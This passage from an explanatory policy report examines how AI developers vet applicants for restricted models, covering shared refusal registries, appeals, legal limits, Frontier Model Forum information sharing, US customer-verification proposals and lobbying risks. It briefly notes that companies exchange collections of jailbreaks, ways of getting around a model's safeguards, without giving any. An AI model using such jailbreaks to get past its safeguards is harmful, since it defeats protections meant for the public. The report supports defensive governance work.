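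To share findings, providers have to know they are talking about the same person. Names and birth dates produce false matches. If each provider keeps only a document number scrambled with its own secret key, it can't compare its records with anyone else's. A neutral operator could hold one key and do the scrambling for all providers. Scrambling without a key wouldn't protect anyone, because there are only a billion nine-digit numbers and a computer can quickly try them all. For organizations, the operator should record the owners as well as the registration number, since the owners can start another company.

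The companies also need a common standard of evidence. The banks' "reasonable basis" is enough to justify asking another company a question, but it is too low a standard for shutting somebody out. Each entry should give the kind of finding, the evidence for it and the date. The company that receives it should investigate for itself rather than refuse automatically.

A company should be able to add an entry to the shared list only if it has evidence of its own. Otherwise, a mistaken entry can appear to be confirmed by later entries that were based on it. For example, if one company wrongly lists a virologist, a second company may refuse the virologist because of that entry and then add its own. When the virologist appeals to the first company, its reviewer may reject the appeal because two companies seem to have reached the same conclusion.

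People need a way to correct errors in an AI registry. Americans can see and dispute what a credit bureau holds about them, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. An AI registry could similarly tell people when a company lists them, let them appeal to someone outside that company, and delete entries after a couple of years. The operator should log which companies consulted each entry so that, if it later removes the entry, it can tell those companies to reopen their decisions.

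Companies need legal protection to share refusals. Competitors who agree not to serve a customer may face an antitrust claim, particularly if that customer competes with one of them. The risk is lower if they share facts and each decides alone. In Europe, data protection law limits when private companies can keep records of criminal offenses and when they can make decisions entirely by software. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score, so adding a customer to a shared registry might also count if companies follow the registry automatically.

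A developer could start without a registry by getting applicants' permission to contact other providers, then asking each provider whether it ever removed the applicant for misuse or caught them submitting false evidence. There are only a handful of large providers, so this takes a few messages per applicant, which is manageable for the upper tiers. Permission reduces the privacy problem, although European regulators may doubt that people consent freely when they can't get access otherwise.

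### What AI companies share now

AI providers share safety information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about model vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access, and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

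Refused applicants aren't a listed category. A company could probably report someone who forged an application as a threat, but the other members might not be free to act on the report, because the agreement limits them to listed uses, such as improving threat detection and preparing for incidents. Section 314(b) expressly lets a bank use shared information to decide whether to open an account, but the Forum's published list has no equivalent use. Adding one, along with a category for forged applications, would be a modest extension of an agreement that already has legal and technical arrangements in place.

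In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). This comes closer to sharing information about customers, because Anthropic had identified such campaigns partly from the accounts' payment methods and timing. But the arrangement covers people who copy models, and a criminal who wants one exploit would look quite different.

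Even a perfect list would cover only the Forum's members. The Forum hopes to add more companies, but people can download an open-weight model without applying to anyone for access.

### Which duties are law

No general US law appears to require an AI developer to verify who uses its restricted models. Sanctions and export controls can require developers to find out something about a user, as the June 2026 directive did, but most of the checks in the access programs are voluntary.

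| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Not dealing with people on US sanctions lists | Law |
| Verifying foreign customers of US cloud providers | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never finalized |
| Screening buyers of synthetic DNA in the US | Not a general legal duty; a Senate bill would require it |
| Showing new models to the US government before release | Voluntary; a Senate bill would require it |
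| Reducing serious risks from the most capable models in the EU | Law, but vetting users is only one way to do it |
| Sharing threats through the Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary agreement |

The United States came closest to a KYC rule with a proposal for cloud providers. A January 2021 executive order told the Commerce Department to write the rule, and three years later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required companies that rent out computing power to verify their foreign customers' identities, and it also set requirements for foreign resellers. A policy database that archives the proposal as the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists it as proposed but not finalized.

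The proposal also covered the use of rented computers to train large AI models. That part rested on an October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, according to an official White House notice (2025). The same notice lists the 2021 order without mentioning a revocation, so Commerce could probably still finish the customer checks. They would apply to people who rent computers to run their own software, including an open-weight model, but probably not to someone who only sends prompts to Claude.

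Congress has taken up parts of the same problem. In January 2026, the House passed a bill on remote use of controlled chips, which still needed approval from the Senate and the president, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. The bill would also require KYC rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes the reporting as voluntary and explains that current law generally bars companies from disclosing customers' records to the government. A developer that plans to report a suspicious applicant to the authorities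 should therefore ask a lawyer first, even if it is sure of the evidence.

Sellers of synthetic DNA are in a similar position. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, which put pressure on suppliers without regulating them directly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, but more than a year later the new version was still to come, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Cotton's office in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). Researchers and former White House officials were still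 calling for mandatory screening in June, in an open letter covered in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

The main federal measures on frontier models concern the models rather than their users. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require at least 21 days of access, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The law firm thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass before the end of the session.

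Leading AI companies have proposed another route, a self-regulatory body modeled on FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. This model could suit a shared exclusion list well because FINRA already publishes brokers' disciplinary records and lets brokers go to arbitration to have a false complaint removed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. It doesn't require them to check users' identities, but the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. If a developer relies on vetting to show that a model is safe enough, a European regulator could therefore ask whether the vetting works.

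### The government's part in choosing who gets access

The US government has influenced who gets access, though no law sets out its role. It helps review every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access. Anthropic sets no target for how long those reviews take, and in its public instructions it doesn't name the agency involved or say whether that agency can veto an applicant.

In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. The restricted release lasted about two weeks. Sobhan reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Roughly 100 organizations got access to restricted models through the federal process that summer. De Mooy argues that without published criteria, researchers and smaller firms will never have the standing to negotiate access.

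These requests are hard to refuse, and Anthropic immediately complied with the one about SK Telecom. A developer can at least record who made each request, its legal authority and how long it applies. Where the law allows, the developer should also tell the applicant that the decision came from the government. Otherwise the applicant may spend weeks improving evidence that had no bearing on the decision.

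### Whether the selection criteria should be secret

There is a reasonable security argument for secrecy. Published criteria can help a front company prepare, as they helped GAO's investigators, and a published list of approved organizations would show hackers where to steal access. The government may also know from an informant that a respectable company works for a foreign intelligence service, and explaining the refusal could then expose the informant.

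These arguments support keeping some evidence and names secret, but not the criteria. The government publishes its criteria for security clearances, even though clearances protect much more sensitive secrets. Someone who loses a clearance generally gets a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and can appeal. De Mooy asks for much the same for AI developers, with written reasons and an appeal to a different authority.

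Secret criteria also make mistakes harder to find. If an official confuses two companies with similar names, the company wrongly refused can't point out the error, because it doesn't know why it was refused.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that secrecy may drive allies away. It contrasts the classified threshold in the US order with the EU's power to evaluate models, which rests on a published law. Countries that can lose access overnight without explanation have more reason to use Chinese open-weight models, whose users no American company can vet or monitor.

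### Lobbying for access

An organization can also game a program without lying, by using influence instead of evidence to get in. A bank that spends millions on AI might ask its account manager at the provider to speed up its application, or a company with a Washington office might ask an official to put it on the approved list. If the reviewer skips a check to please them, nobody may notice that the bank stores its API keys carelessly, and smaller applicants wait longer.

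The incentive is strong because approved firms gain a commercial advantage over the rest, as the Comcast paper argued. RUSI notes that AI developers may also profit from being the government's trusted partners, which gives them a reason to go along with its requests. There is no public evidence that any organization lobbied its way onto the federal list, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the criteria are not published.

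Uniform rules should help prevent regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage, because an organization gains less from lobbying if officials can't make exceptions. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform standards for DNA screening would help prevent capture. Two of them work for a group that campaigns for mandatory screening. Large firms can still lobby over the standard itself, for example by asking for an annual audit that small competitors can't afford.

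A company's vetting team shouldn't report to the sales department, and it should log every message from a salesperson, executive or official about an application. Some of these messages will be legitimate. For example, if a hospital is under attack and needs access that night, a senior reviewer could grant it for a week and finish the checks during that week.

The log also lets the developer measure favoritism. Suppose a second reviewer re-examines 80 approved applications, with the names and any mention of outside contact removed. Outsiders had pushed for approval of 40 of them. If the second reviewer would have refused 12 of those 40 but only 3 of the other 40, outside pressure probably got some applicants approved. Ordinary covert tests would miss this, because no outsider pushes for the fake companies they use.
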